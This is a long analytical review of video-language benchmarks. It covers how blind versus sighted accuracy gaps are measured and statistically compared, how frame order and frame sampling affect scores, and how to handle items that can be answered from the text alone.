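The gap sometimes adds information to the score with video. Llama 3.2 11B scored 42.7% with the video, about the same as Nemotron, but its gap was 10.5 points and Nemotron's was 2.5. Judging by Lee's confidence intervals for three of the models, the standard error of a difference between two gaps is about three points. The eight-point difference between Llama and Nemotron is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but the six highest gaps are within six points of each other, so their order means little.

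### Why a better language model can have a smaller gap

A model can't score above 100%, so its gap can't exceed 100% minus its blind accuracy. The blind scores that Zhang and colleagues report for Video-MME limit the gap to 60.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 41.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Suppose two models can each answer the same 50 of 100 items from the frames, and neither ever guesses. Model A can also answer 20 items from the text alone, 10 of which it can also answer from the frames. It scores 20% without the video and 60% with it, a gap of 40 points. Model B can answer 50 items from the text alone, 25 of which it can also answer from the frames. It scores 50% without the video and 75% with it, so its gap is only 25 points, even though both models can answer the same items from the frames.

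One remedy is to divide the gap by the largest value it could have had:

normalised gap = (sighted accuracy − blind accuracy) / (1 − blind accuracy)

The normalised gap is the proportion by which the video reduces a model's errors. Adding the video cuts model A's errors from 80 to 40 and model B's from 50 to 25, so both have a normalised gap of 50%.

The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. In the table, InternVL2-8B has a slightly larger gap than Qwen2-VL-72B (27.2 points against 25.7). But adding the video reduced InternVL2-8B's errors by 39.5% and Qwen2-VL-72B's by 43.6%, so Qwen2-VL-72B has the larger normalised gap. Neither difference is large enough to show which model makes better use of video. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ranks second of the twenty models by raw gap but seventh by normalised gap.

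The normalised gap also makes it unnecessary to correct for guessing. As in the earlier correction, let c be the chance level, and let k_b and k_s be the shares of answers that a model can work out without and with the video. If it guesses at random on the rest:

visual gap = (k_s − k_b)(1 − c)

normalised gap = (k_s − k_b) / (1 − k_b)

Only the first formula depends on the chance level. If the video lets a model work out another 40% of the answers, its gap is only 30 points on four-option items and 20 points on two-option items.

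Even the normalised gap depends on more than a model's vision. It was equal for models A and B only because the items they could answer from the text were spread evenly over those they could and couldn't answer from the frames. Suppose B could answer just as many items from the frames as before, but 40 of them were among the 50 it could answer from the text. It would then have scored 60% with the video, and its normalised gap would have been 20%. This kind of overlap may well happen in practice, since some items are easy in every condition, and the items a strong language model can't answer from the text are mostly hard ones.

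### Do newer and larger models improve only at reading the questions?

Zhang and colleagues compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B with its 32-billion-parameter version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They report that a larger or newer model scores higher with the text alone, while the gain from adding the video often stays about the same or shrinks. They conclude that larger models improve mainly because of stronger language skills.

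A flat gap doesn't support that conclusion when the blind score is rising. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 85.1% on Video-MME with the video and no subtitles. Zhang and colleagues report a blind score of 53.3%, so the gap is 31.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2% blind, so it would need 90.0% with the video to have the same gap. It would then make a third fewer errors with the video than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and the normalised gap would rise from 68% to 76%.

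Zhang and colleagues also cite the rise in blind scores within model families as evidence. Without the video, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored an average of 8.9 points higher than the 7B model across three benchmarks. But a rise in the blind score can't show that language accounts for most of the improvement unless we also know how much the score with the video rose.

Where both scores are available, the pattern varies:

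| Change of model | Change with video (points) | Change without video (points) | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B to 7B | +5.8 | −2.9 | +8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 32B (4-bit) | +0.5 | +3.6 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 72B (4-bit) | +7.3 | +4.4 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 | +5.8 | +3.0 | +2.8 |

The first three rows use Lee's Video-MME scores. The last row combines blind scores from Zhang and colleagues with sighted scores from the Qwen3-VL report, so differences in settings could explain some of the change. The gap shrinks only between the 7B and 32B models, which is one of the two comparisons Zhang and colleagues chose. Most of these changes are within the margin of error, but they don't support the idea that larger models improve only at using the text.

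### One significant result and one non-significant result

Lee's main statistical argument for separating accuracy from visual dependence is the MVBench comparison mentioned earlier. InternVL2-8B significantly outscored Qwen2-VL-7B with the video (p = 0.0003) but not with a black screen (p = 0.53), which Lee calls a "dissociation".

The first p-value is for a test of whether the models differ with the video, and the second is for a test of whether they differ without it. Neither test shows whether the first difference is larger than the second, which one needs to know to say that the models gain different amounts from the video.

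*Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* illustrates the mistake with p-values of 0.009 and 0.011. At a threshold of 0.01, only the first is significant, although the evidence is almost equally strong for both. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites a review of 520 neuroscience articles that found the mistake in about half of the articles whose design made it possible.

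#### The test that would answer the question

The right test is for an *interaction*, which here is the difference between one model's lead with the video and its lead without it. On MVBench, InternVL2-8B led by 7.2 points with the video (74.2% against 67.0%) and by 1.6 points without it (47.6% against 46.0%). The interaction is also the difference between the two models' gaps, which is 26.6 − 20.8 = 5.8 points using the gaps that Lee reports.

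To test it:

1. For each model, take Lee's score of −1, 0 or +1 on every item (sighted minus blind).
2. On each item, subtract the second model's value from the first model's. The result lies between −2 and +2.
3. Average these results over all items to get the difference between the gaps.
4. Reverse the signs of the item results at random, thousands of times, and recalculate the average each time. Items about the same clip should change sign together.
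5. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

Anyone can run this test on Lee's published item results, and the paper's confidence intervals allow a rough estimate without it. The p-value would be about 0.13 if the two models' item results were unrelated, and about 0.07 if they were correlated at 0.3, about as strongly as on Video-MME. The data therefore suggest, but don't establish, that InternVL2-8B gained more from the video than Qwen2-VL-7B did. The evidence of a difference is stronger for InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-Video-7B, whose gaps differ by 8.0 points. The same method gives a p-value between about 0.01 and 0.04 for that pair, before correcting for testing several pairs.

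Even a significant interaction here wouldn't support Lee's broader claim. InternVL2-8B has both the highest accuracy of the three models on MVBench and the largest gap, as we would expect if more accurate models relied more on the video.

On Video-MME, Lee reports a dissociation in the other direction, with Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B differing significantly without the video (p = 0.0008) but not with it (p = 0.09). Qwen2-VL-7B was ahead in both conditions, by about seven points without the video and about four with it. These gaps differ by about three points, which is no more than the standard error. One difference can therefore be significant and the other not, even when there is little sign of an interaction.

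Some of the published figures also need checking. On MVBench with the video, InternVL2-8B correctly answered 58 items that Qwen2-VL-7B got wrong, and Qwen2-VL-7B correctly answered 28 that InternVL2-8B got wrong. Those counts give p = 0.001 rather than the published 0.0003, though the difference is still significant. For Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-Video-7B, the counts imply a difference of five points, but the reported accuracies differ by only 0.8 points.

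### When one of the runs goes wrong

InternVL2-76B scored 30.8% with the video and 35.7% with a black screen. It is more likely that something went wrong in the model's run than that it can't use video or is confused by it, because InternVL2-2B, a far smaller model from the same series, scored 51.3% with the video.

To fit the largest models onto one graphics processor, Lee used *4-bit quantisation*, which saves memory by storing a model's internal numbers less precisely. OpenGVLab's download page for its model, *InternVL2-Llama3-76B*, warns that the 4-bit method Lee used can cause large errors in the vision encoder, so that the model may "fail to understand images". OpenGVLab's *Quick Start of InternVL2 Series* also tells users to avoid the method.

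The same fault may explain why InternVL2.5-78B scored 45.2% both with and without video. According to OpenGVLab's *InternVL2_5-78B*, the model uses a later version of the same encoder. Lee acknowledges that quantisation probably damaged InternVL2-76B, and draws conclusions about model size only from models run at higher precision. But Lee also attributes the accuracy of both models entirely to language, which may be true of the compressed copies but doesn't tell us how the original models behave. 4-bit quantisation doesn't always cause this problem, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the model with the largest gap, was also a 4-bit copy.

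#### Did Qwen3-VL get worse at using video?

A run with the video can also go wrong in less obvious ways. Lee reports that Qwen3-VL depends less on the video than the older Qwen2.5-VL at every size. For example, the gap is 10.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 29.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The developers' own Video-MME scores for Qwen3-VL are much higher than Lee's:

| Model | Lee, with video (%) | Developers, with video (%) | Difference (points) |
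|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 44.7 | 61.9 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.4 | 71.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.7 | 76.6 | 20.9 |

According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the developers sampled two frames per second, up to 2,048 per video, while Lee used at most 32 frames and a subset of the items. Lee also used a 4-bit copy of the 32B model. But the small number of frames and the choice of items don't seem to have hurt the older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It scored 63.0% in Lee's test and 60.7% when Zhang and colleagues tested it on Video-MME with 32 frames. Doubling the number of frames raised that second score by only 1.6 points.

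Qwen3-VL may cope badly with so few frames, or Lee's software may not have passed the frames to it correctly. A software problem would also fit Lee's observation that Qwen3-VL gained little from seeing several frames instead of one. The 8B model's 20-point shortfall is larger than the 19-point difference between its gap and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. The apparent decline could therefore come entirely from the test conditions, and it shouldn't be treated as a finding about Qwen3-VL until someone repeats the comparison in a setup where its sighted score is close to the developers'.

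#### Missing answers

Missing answers have a similar effect. Lee says that Qwen2-VL-7B's overall gap counts its 53 missing answers as wrong, but the reported gap of 24 points matches the item results only if those answers are left out. Counting them as wrong gives a gap of 19 points.

A faulty blind run makes the gap too large. In Lee's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has the second-largest gap of the twenty models, partly because it scored only 23.7% with a black screen, slightly below chance. Zhang and colleagues measured 38.7% for it without the video. Their prompt encouraged guessing, while Lee allowed only 16 tokens per answer, so refusals or cut-off answers may explain the low score in Lee's run. If Lee had also measured 38.7%, the gap would be 16.5 points, about half the reported one. The two studies used different items, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 15-point difference,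 because Qwen2.5-VL-7B's blind scores differ by only six points between the studies.

### Comparing models on groups of items

Instead of reducing each model to one gap, researchers can compare sighted scores on different kinds of item. Feng and colleagues do this with the groups from VBenchComp. On the 500 items of EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 65.8% and LLaVA-Video-7B 61.8%. The percentages for each group convert into these numbers of correct answers:

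| Group | Items | Qwen2-VL-7B correct | LLaVA-Video-7B correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Answerable | 133 | 113 | 96 | +17 |
| Semantic | 182 | 152 | 150 | +2 |
| Temporal | 45 | 17 | 21 | −4 |
| Others | 140 | 47 | 42 | +5 |
| All | 500 | 329 | 309 | +20 |

Of the 20 items in Qwen2-VL-7B's net lead, 17 come from the group that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could both answer without the video. The overall score doesn't show this. The lead within that group is unlikely to be chance. The published totals don't show how often Qwen2-VL-7B and the model it leads disagreed, but even the least favourable overlap in their answers would give a p-value of about 0.03.

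Feng and colleagues attribute the lead to a stronger language model. The group scores alone can't establish that, because both models had the video and may have used it on these items too. Both models are also built on Qwen2 language models, according to Lee, so any difference in language ability would have to come mostly from later training.

However, Lee's blind runs on EgoSchema support part of the explanation. With a black screen, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 30.4% and LLaVA-Video-7B scored 20.6%, which is about chance, so Qwen2-VL-7B was better at answering from the text. Its lead fell from 9.8 points to 5.4 with the video. But the gaps between scores with and without video, 26.4 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and 30.8 for LLaVA-Video-7B, are too close to show that LLaVA-Video-7B gained more from the video.

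The Temporal result is much weaker. Feng and colleagues take the scores of 37.8% and 46.7% as a sign that Qwen2-VL-7B is worse at following events over time, but the difference is only four of the 45 items. Even if LLaVA-Video-7B got every item right that Qwen2-VL-7B did, plus four more, a paired test would give p = 0.125. Any other pattern of disagreement would give a higher value, so the difference cannot be significant on these items. If two models disagreed on 30% of items, a test would need about 300 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

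LLaVA-Video-7B also leads on Video-MME's 371 Temporal items, by 42.6% to 36.7%, or about 22 items. Feng and colleagues don't report how many items only one of the models got right, so we can't tell whether that lead is statistically significant.

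## Does needing visual input mean needing moving video?

An item can need visual input without needing moving video. For example, a model can only guess the colour of a bowl without the clip, but a single photograph of the bowl would be enough to answer correctly. If a model fails an item without the video and succeeds with it, we know only that some visual information probably helped. To find out what kind, researchers give models inputs that contain progressively more of the original video.

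On most benchmarks tested this way, showing the frames in the right order adds little to models' scores. That could be because the questions don't depend on order or because the models can't follow it. Frames sampled from long videos are also often so far apart that they show no movement in any order.

### From no frames to the whole sequence

| Input | What it adds | What it leaves uncontrolled |
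|---|---|---|
| No frames | Nothing beyond the question and options | Textual cues and lucky guesses |
| One frame | Objects, people, setting and on-screen text | Which moment the frame shows |
| Captions of several frames | Events from several moments, usually in order | Details that the captions omit |
| Several frames, shuffled | Visual detail from several moments | Clues to the original order, and confusion caused by the odd input |
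| The same frames in order | The sequence | Whatever happened between the frames |

Captions don't fit neatly between one frame and several, because they lose visual detail but keep the order of events.

Which single frame a test uses also matters. Lee picks one at random, Lim and colleagues take the middle one, and Rahman takes the first. Rahman points out that the first frame can reveal the answer to a question about order, because it shows which event came first.

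Shuffled frames can also carry clues to their original order. Some models receive a written timestamp before each frame, and if the timestamps move with the frames, a model could in principle use them to work out that order. Rahman therefore runs the test both with the timestamps moved and with them left in place.

### Lee's four conditions

Lee tested sixteen open models on the same 600 Video-MME items under four conditions: a black screen, one repeated frame, shuffled frames and ordered frames. The table shows six of the models.

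| Model | Black screen (%) | One frame (%) | Shuffled (%) | Ordered (%) | Gain from order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (4-bit) | 37.7 | 48.2 | 62.5 | 70.3 | +7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 63.0 | +5.8 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 34.2 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 58.5 | +3.5 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1 | 44.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | +1.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 31.2 | 42.0 | 57.5 | 58.3 | +0.8 |
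| Qwen2-VL-2B | 31.3 | 37.7 | 47.5 | 47.2 | −0.3 |

For ten of the sixteen models, the largest gain came from going from one frame to several different ones, which accounted for between 44% and 65% of the total gain from the video. Most of the exceptions are the Qwen3-VL models and the two large InternVL copies, whose runs may have been faulty.

This doesn't show that the items need several frames. Suppose the bowl appears in only one of 32 sampled frames. A randomly chosen frame will miss it 31 times out of 32, so the model does much better with all 32 frames, even though the one showing the bowl would have been enough.

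Models gained at most 7.8 points from temporal order, with a median gain of 1.8. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the largest gain, a net of about 47 items. Even if shuffling had switched 30% of its answers between right and wrong, that gain would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero. This model evidently used order on some items, so Lee goes too far in concluding that no current architecture uses temporal order at this sampling rate.

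The sampling also limits what the test can show. Lee took one frame every four seconds, up to 32 per video. The average Video-MME clip lasts about 17 minutes, so its frames would be roughly half a minute apart. Putting them back in order restores the order of scenes, but not the motion in a short action such as throwing a ball.

### How far do one frame or a set of captions get?

Song and colleagues compared single frames and captions with video on 78 benchmarks. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from one frame, and Claude Opus 5 answered from captions of 32 frames, which a separate model wrote without seeing the question.

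Scores with one frame came within five points of the video reference score on only 8 benchmarks. They were typically just 3.3 points above the best text-only score. Scores with captions came within five points of the reference on 23 benchmarks and exceeded it on 9.

The caption result overstates how well captions can replace video, because the reference score usually came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the stronger Claude Opus 5 read the captions. With 32 real frames, Claude scored 81% on Video-MME and Gemini 70%, so Claude could lose a lot of information by reading captions and still match Gemini's score with the video. When Song and colleagues used Claude for the reference instead, the number of benchmarks that broke at the stage with single frames and captions fell from 27 to 22.

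Lim and colleagues tested the same models on several kinds of input, which makes the comparison fairer. Across their 14 benchmarks, Eagle2.5 scored 35.6% with text alone, 42.2% with the middle frame, 44.0% with eight captions and 52.2% with up to 128 shuffled frames. Qwen3-VL scored 36.2%, 40.2%, 45.0% and 50.7% on the same inputs. Shuffled frames beat captions even though only the captions kept the order of events. Either the captions left out useful details, or eight of them covered too little of the video.

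Extra frames help much more on some benchmarks than on others. In Song and colleagues' tests, going from one frame to 32 raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 67% to 68% on MMWorld and from 59% to 78% on EgoSchema.

### Shuffled frames keep most of the score

Song and colleagues then shuffled the frames on 51 benchmarks that had resisted the text, single-frame and caption tests. The models kept a median of 96% of the accuracy they had with 32 ordered frames. When all the frames came from one continuous tenth of the video, they kept 78%.

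Shuffling a video's frames removes their order but keeps all the images. On VideoMathQA, which asks mathematical questions about videos, Gemini kept its full score when the frames were shuffled, but only 39% of that score when it was given a tenth of the video. It needed to see much of the video, but the order of the frames hardly mattered.

A figure like 96% makes order look less important than it is, because it includes answers that the model could get without any frames. Qwen3-VL-8B's scores show how much this can matter:

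| Benchmark | No frames (%) | Shuffled (%) | Ordered (%) | Share of ordered score kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 40 | 64 | 66 | 97 |
| TVBench | 37 | 37 | 50 | 74 |

On Video-MME, shuffling the frames removed only 2 of the 26 points the model had gained from seeing them. On TVBench, whose designers tried to make shuffled frames useless, the model kept 74% of its score after shuffling but lost nearly all the points it had gained from the frames. The effect of shuffling is therefore better measured against the visual gap, meaning the points gained from the frames, than against the total score.

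### Do the items not need order, or can the models not use it?

The best evidence that many items don't need frame order is that shuffling the frames affects the same model very differently on different benchmarks. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better on Video-MME with shuffled frames than with ordered ones. On TVBench, shuffling cut its score from 63% to about 30%, which is roughly chance. The model can clearly use order when the items require it, at least in TVBench's clips.

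Rahman found equally large differences within one benchmark, TempCompass, which asks five types of question about short videos. The table gives average gains for two families of open models, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL.

| Question type | Molmo2: all frames over one (points) | Qwen3-VL: all frames over one (points) | Molmo2: ordered over shuffled (points) | Qwen3-VL: ordered over shuffled (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
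| Change of attribute | 46 | 52 | 37 | 37 |
| Order of events | 29 | 21 | 33 | 30 |
| Direction of movement | 17 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Action | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Questions about speed benefit from several frames but hardly at all from their order, and questions about actions benefit little from either. In Lee's test on Video-MME, order made almost no difference to Qwen3-VL-8B. The large gains from order on TempCompass show that this family of models can use order in some cases, but not that it could do so across a 17-minute video.

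There is also evidence for the other explanation. Shuffling frames can lower a model's accuracy only if the model did well with the frames in order. On IntPhys 2, a test of intuitive physics, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57% with ordered frames, not far above chance, and did about as well with shuffled ones. This result doesn't show whether the questions need order, because the model could barely answer them either way.

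A model can also seem unaffected by shuffling because it assumes that events run in their usual direction. This assumption will often lead to the right answer for an ordinary clip, even with its frames shuffled. Rahman tested this with 95 TempCompass clips that play backwards. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79% on the original clips and 56% on the reversed ones. When it was wrong about a reversed clip, it gave the answer for the forward version 75% of the time, about twice the rate expected from random errors. One reversed construction time-lapse looks like a demolition, but models described the building as "being constructed".

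Neither explanation quite fits the manual review by Lim and colleagues, which restored 804 items that models had answered from shuffled frames. The restored questions ask about order, but a model doesn't necessarily have to follow the order to answer them. It can answer from a single frame if none of the other options appears in the clip, as with the question about the basketball coach. A question requires a model to follow the order only if the wrong options describe things that happen at other times in the same video, as they do in TVBench's questions about sequences of actions.

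### Where does the model get the order from?

A large drop in score after shuffling the frames shows that a model uses their order, but not that it works out the order from the pictures. Video models also attach position codes to their visual tokens to mark each frame's place in the sequence. In an ordinary video, these codes match the order of events in the pictures.

Rahman separated the effect of frame order from that of the position codes by playing clips backwards while leaving the codes in their forward order. On TVBench's questions about the direction of movement, where chance is 25%, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the answer that matched the reversed frames 65% of the time and the forward answer 5% of the time. Molmo2-8B gave the reversed answer 8% of the time and the forward answer 67% of the time. When Rahman let the codes follow the reversed frames, Molmo2-8B gave the reversed answer 60% of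 the time.

Molmo2 therefore relied on the position codes when they conflicted with the pictures, while Qwen3-VL relied on the pictures. An ordinary shuffling test can't reveal this difference, and the two model families had similar scores on TempCompass. The conflict is artificial, so this result doesn't mean that Molmo2 misreads ordinary videos.

### What if the model never received the decisive frame?

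If the sampled frames miss the decisive moment, an item that requires the video can look as if the video doesn't help. The model has to guess both with and without the frames, so its visual gap on that item will average zero.

This is likely in long videos. If frames are s seconds apart and an event lasts d seconds, the chance that at least one frame shows it is d/s, or 100% if d is larger than s. If 32 frames are sampled from an hour-long video, they are about 112 seconds apart and have only about a 4% chance of showing a five-second event. With 600 frames, they are six seconds apart and the chance rises to 83%.

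Song and colleagues tested the effect of more frames by giving Claude Opus 5 between 32 and 600 per video:

| Benchmark | 32 frames (%) | 128 frames (%) | 512 frames (%) | 600 frames (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeScope | 64 | 78 | 89 | 91 |
| LVBench | 57 | 64 | 74 | 75 |
| Video-MME | 81 | 83 | 85 | 85 |
| HourVideo | 25 | 26 | 26 | 23 |

Extra frames raised scores by five points or more on 18 of the 30 benchmarks whose videos averaged at least five minutes. A visual gap can therefore depend heavily on the number of frames. On LVBench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 21% without frames, 37% with 32 and 48% with 128, so its gap grew from 16 to 27 points.

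A flat score doesn't prove that 32 frames were enough. On HourVideo, Claude stayed close to the 20% chance level, so it may not have been able to use the extra frames. Song and colleagues also caution that the gains depend on how well a model handles long inputs.

Evidence can also be missing because the frames are too small. In another experiment, Song and colleagues found that 11 benchmarks benefited more from sharper frames and 3 from more frequent ones, while the choice made little difference on the rest. Sharper frames helped with small details, such as those on slides or in endoscopy footage.

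Letting the model choose what to look at can also help. On the 840 hard items that Song and colleagues selected, tools for extracting and enlarging frames raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy by 19.8 points. The tools also gave the model sharper images and more chances to inspect them, so the gain didn't come only from finding moments it had missed.

Automatic frame selection has helped less. Lim and colleagues used a retrieval method to pick 16 relevant frames for each item that survived their filter. This raised accuracy by 1.4 points for Eagle2.5 and 2.3 for Qwen3-VL. When they gave Eagle2.5 the correct segment on a subset of these items, its score rose by 15.8 points. The gains were measured on different sets of items, but the gap suggests that the retrieval method often misses the right moment.

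#### Which frames matter?

Ok and Lee (2025), in *TempCore*, measured how much each item depends on the choice of frames. (This is Jaeho Lee, not Jae Joong Lee, who ran the four-condition test.) An image-matching model ranked the frames by how well they fit the question and its correct answer. Eight models with up to 8 billion parameters answered once from the 32 best-matching frames and once from the 32 worst-matching ones. Average accuracy was higher with the best-matching frames, by 3.5 points on three benchmarks with shorter videos and by 10.2 points on three with longer ones.

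An item counts as "temporally sensitive" if more than half of the models get it wrong when a grey image replaces the frames, and if the choice of frames changes the number of models that answer correctly by at least two. The share of items that qualify ranges from 5.5% on MVBench to 31.0% on MLVU.

The name is misleading because an item can depend on which frames are chosen without involving time. If a sign appears for three seconds in an hour-long film, a model can read it from a single frame, as long as that frame comes from those three seconds.

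Ok and Lee describe frame sensitivity as necessary but not sufficient evidence of temporal reasoning. It doesn't seem to be necessary, because their method spreads the frames it chooses over as many different seconds as possible. For a clip of 32 seconds or less, both sets of frames include one from every second, so a question about the order of events could need the sequence and still show no sensitivity. This may partly explain the low figure for MVBench, whose clips are short.

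Ok and Lee also tried up to 50 different stretches of each video and counted an item as solved if any of them led to a correct answer. This raised average accuracy on Video-MME from 46.4% with evenly spaced frames to 73.9%. Much of the increase could come from the extra attempts, since a model that gets 50 attempts will often guess right at least once. Accuracy rose by 31.6 points on items where the best-matching frames had worked better than the worst-matching ones, but it also rose by 25.1 points on items where that choice had made little difference.

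#### Does a higher frame rate settle the matter?

Lee argues that sparse sampling doesn't explain the weak results on temporal questions, because raising the rate from 0.5 to 24 frames per second hardly changed the gap in results between real video and black screens on 100 temporal-reasoning items. The test can't show why frame order adds so little, since it never compared ordered with shuffled frames. Also, if Lee's published limit of 32 frames applied, any video longer than 64 seconds supplied 32 frames at every rate tested.

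Qwen2-VL-7B's gap did vary with frame rate. It was −1 point at the three rates up to 2 frames per second and between 10.5 and 13.2 points at the four rates from 4 upwards. With so few items, some of that difference could be chance. A better test would raise the number of frames along with the rate and run both the shuffled and ordered conditions at each setting.

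## What should be done with items that can be answered without the video?

Benchmark designers can delete these items, keep them and report them separately, rewrite them, or change the format so that the answer can no longer be inferred from the text. Deletion is the easiest to automate, but it discards information and its results go out of date. For an existing benchmark, labeling the items and reporting results for each group is usually better. For a new one, designers can rewrite or pair questions before anyone publishes a score.

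### Deleting the items

To get a more focused score, Feng and colleagues kept only the Semantic and Temporal items from the seven benchmarks they had sorted with VBenchComp. They report that this removes nearly half of the questions and leaves the model rankings "highly consistent". By their counts, it removes slightly more than half (17,026 of 32,396). Of the removed items, 7,478 are LLM-Answerable and 9,548 are in the Others category, so most weren't removed for being answerable from text.

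Feng and colleagues take the stable rankings as a sign that the remaining items are enough to compare models. Using fewer items would save money, since running a 72-billion-parameter model on all seven benchmarks takes about 492 hours on one graphics processor. But stable rankings are weak evidence that the filter chose the right items. Deleting half of the items at random would probably also leave the rankings much the same, and Feng and colleagues didn't test this. If the filter was meant to correct rankings distorted by text-answerable items, the stable rankings mean that either the distortion was small or the filter didn't remove it.

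The published group scores allow a rough check of whether removing these items changes how models rank, assuming every remaining item counts equally. On Video-MME, the six models that Feng and colleagues compare stay in the same order. On EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL-7B falls from fourth place to last, but the bottom three models answered 172, 171 and 169 of the 227 remaining items correctly, which is too close to rank them. Removing items also makes scores less precise because the test is smaller.

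Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, compared a filter with random deletion on VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 template-based questions about things like room size or the order in which objects appear. The answers follow patterns. For example, "2" is correct for more than half of the counting questions. Hand-written filters that used only such answer statistics removed 54% of the items.

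For a copy of LLaVA-Video-7B given extra training on 10,000 similar questions, the filter lowered blind accuracy from 44.7% to 32.0% and sighted accuracy from 57.1% to 48.7%. The visual gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas randomly deleting the same number of items left it at 12.4. Without the extra training, the model's gap grew only from 10.8 to 11.0 points. Brown and colleagues found a large change for only two models, the ones with the highest initial blind scores.

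The filter also changed what the benchmark tests. It removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the remaining 2,362 items as a separate test, not as a replacement for VSI-Bench.

Deleting items that can be answered without the video can remove an entire topic from a benchmark. In DementiaCare-Bench, Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered every question about clinical safety with no video. These questions test knowledge of what a caregiver should do in principle. A caregiving assistant needs this knowledge, even though the questions don't test vision.

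### Why a filter goes out of date

A filter based on blind runs removes the items that the models used could answer at the time. Later models know more, as the rising blind scores on Video-MME show, and they may have trained on questions like the benchmark's. When Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on their 10,000 similar questions, its blind accuracy on VSI-Bench rose by 18.8 points, almost as much as its sighted accuracy (20.4 points). An ordinary blind run before that training would have missed most of the cues that the model learned to use.

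Designers can look for such cues in advance. Brown and colleagues split a test set into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until every item has been tested. This training raised Qwen2-7B's score on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice items, measured as the average probability that the model gives the correct option, from 25.5 to 39.1. The same procedure barely raised scores on MMMU, an image benchmark of academic questions, although GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice items without the images. A designer therefore needs both this procedure, which finds patterns a model could learn from the test itself, and a blind run, which also finds items whose answers a model already knows.

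In an extreme case of deletion, Song and colleagues screened 381,614 multiple-choice items and kept 62,142. They then had Claude Opus 5 check the answers to the 3,000 hardest of these against the frames, and kept 840, or about one in 450 of the original items. The remaining items separate models well. Their signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the spread of the models' scores with the random error in those scores, is 10.8, against 3.7 for the typical source benchmark.

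These 840 items were screened largely with Qwen3-VL-8B, so its blind score on them doesn't show how other models would do. It scored 1.4% without the video, far below chance even with a dozen options per item, because the filter had deleted the items Qwen got right. Claude Opus 5 scored 21.3%, about chance for five-option items.

Filtering out these items may leave a test that is unfair to some models and hard to interpret. Song and colleagues note that filtering against one model family can put that family at a disadvantage. Their answer check may also have favoured Claude, which was later evaluated on the test. Human volunteers scored only 55.0% with the video, so some items either take a lot of work or are faulty.

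Using more models catches more cues but also removes more items because of lucky guesses. *Kairos* (2026), a benchmark about space, time and motion in video, tested five models on each four-option question without the video and removed any question that at least three answered correctly. This removed 19,430 of 25,707 questions (76%). Independent random guesses would have removed only about 10%, so luck explains little of the loss.

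*MIRAGE* (2026) has a stricter rule for image benchmarks, which is to delete any item that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. All the models then face the same items, but adding a model can remove items for all of them. *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 models without images. With that many models, this rule would leave fewer than one in 2,000 four-option items, even if every model were guessing independently at random.

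Whatever the rule, benchmark developers need to record when they ran the filter and which models they used, and someone has to run it again when better models appear. Song and colleagues make this easier by saving the item pool version, the selection settings and the random seed, so that others can rebuild or update the same test.

### Keeping the items and reporting them separately

DementiaCare-Bench keeps its text-answerable items as a control group. This turned out to be useful when Sheikholeslami and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B on 297 held-out questions. Its best score with frames was 3.3 points *lower* than its score without them, which suggests that it gets nothing from the video. The separate scores give a different picture:

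| Group | Without frames (%) | Best score with frames (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Answerable | 92.2 | 82.3 | −9.9 |
| Semantic | 20.9 | 74.1 | +53.2 |
| Temporal | 55.3 | 72.7 | +17.4 |

Frames helped on the items labelled as needing them and hurt on the rest. The benefit doesn't show in the total, because the first group is smaller, and the harm would not have shown if the LLM-Answerable items had been deleted.

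Reporting scores separately for the two groups of items also keeps new results comparable with older ones, and anyone can revise the labels later. But each group has fewer items than the full benchmark, so differences between models are harder to establish. The labels can also be wrong, and people may keep quoting the total score.

### Rewriting the questions

*ReXSonoVQA*, a benchmark of ultrasound procedures, flagged questions that a model answered correctly without the video. Reviewers checked whether the wording gave the answer away or the model had been lucky. They then rewrote the question, generated a new one from the same part of the video, or dropped it. For questions with weak distractors, *ReXSonoVQA* used GPT-5.2 to adapt correct answers from other questions into wrong options that would sound like real answers.

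Even after this revision, Gemini 3 Pro answered 42.2% of the 249 multiple-choice items correctly without the video, well above the 25% chance level. With the video it scored 66.3%. There is no comparable score from before the revision, so we can't tell how much it helped. The free-answer questions were much harder to answer without the video. Gemini got full marks on 19 of 265, compared with 99 when it had the video.

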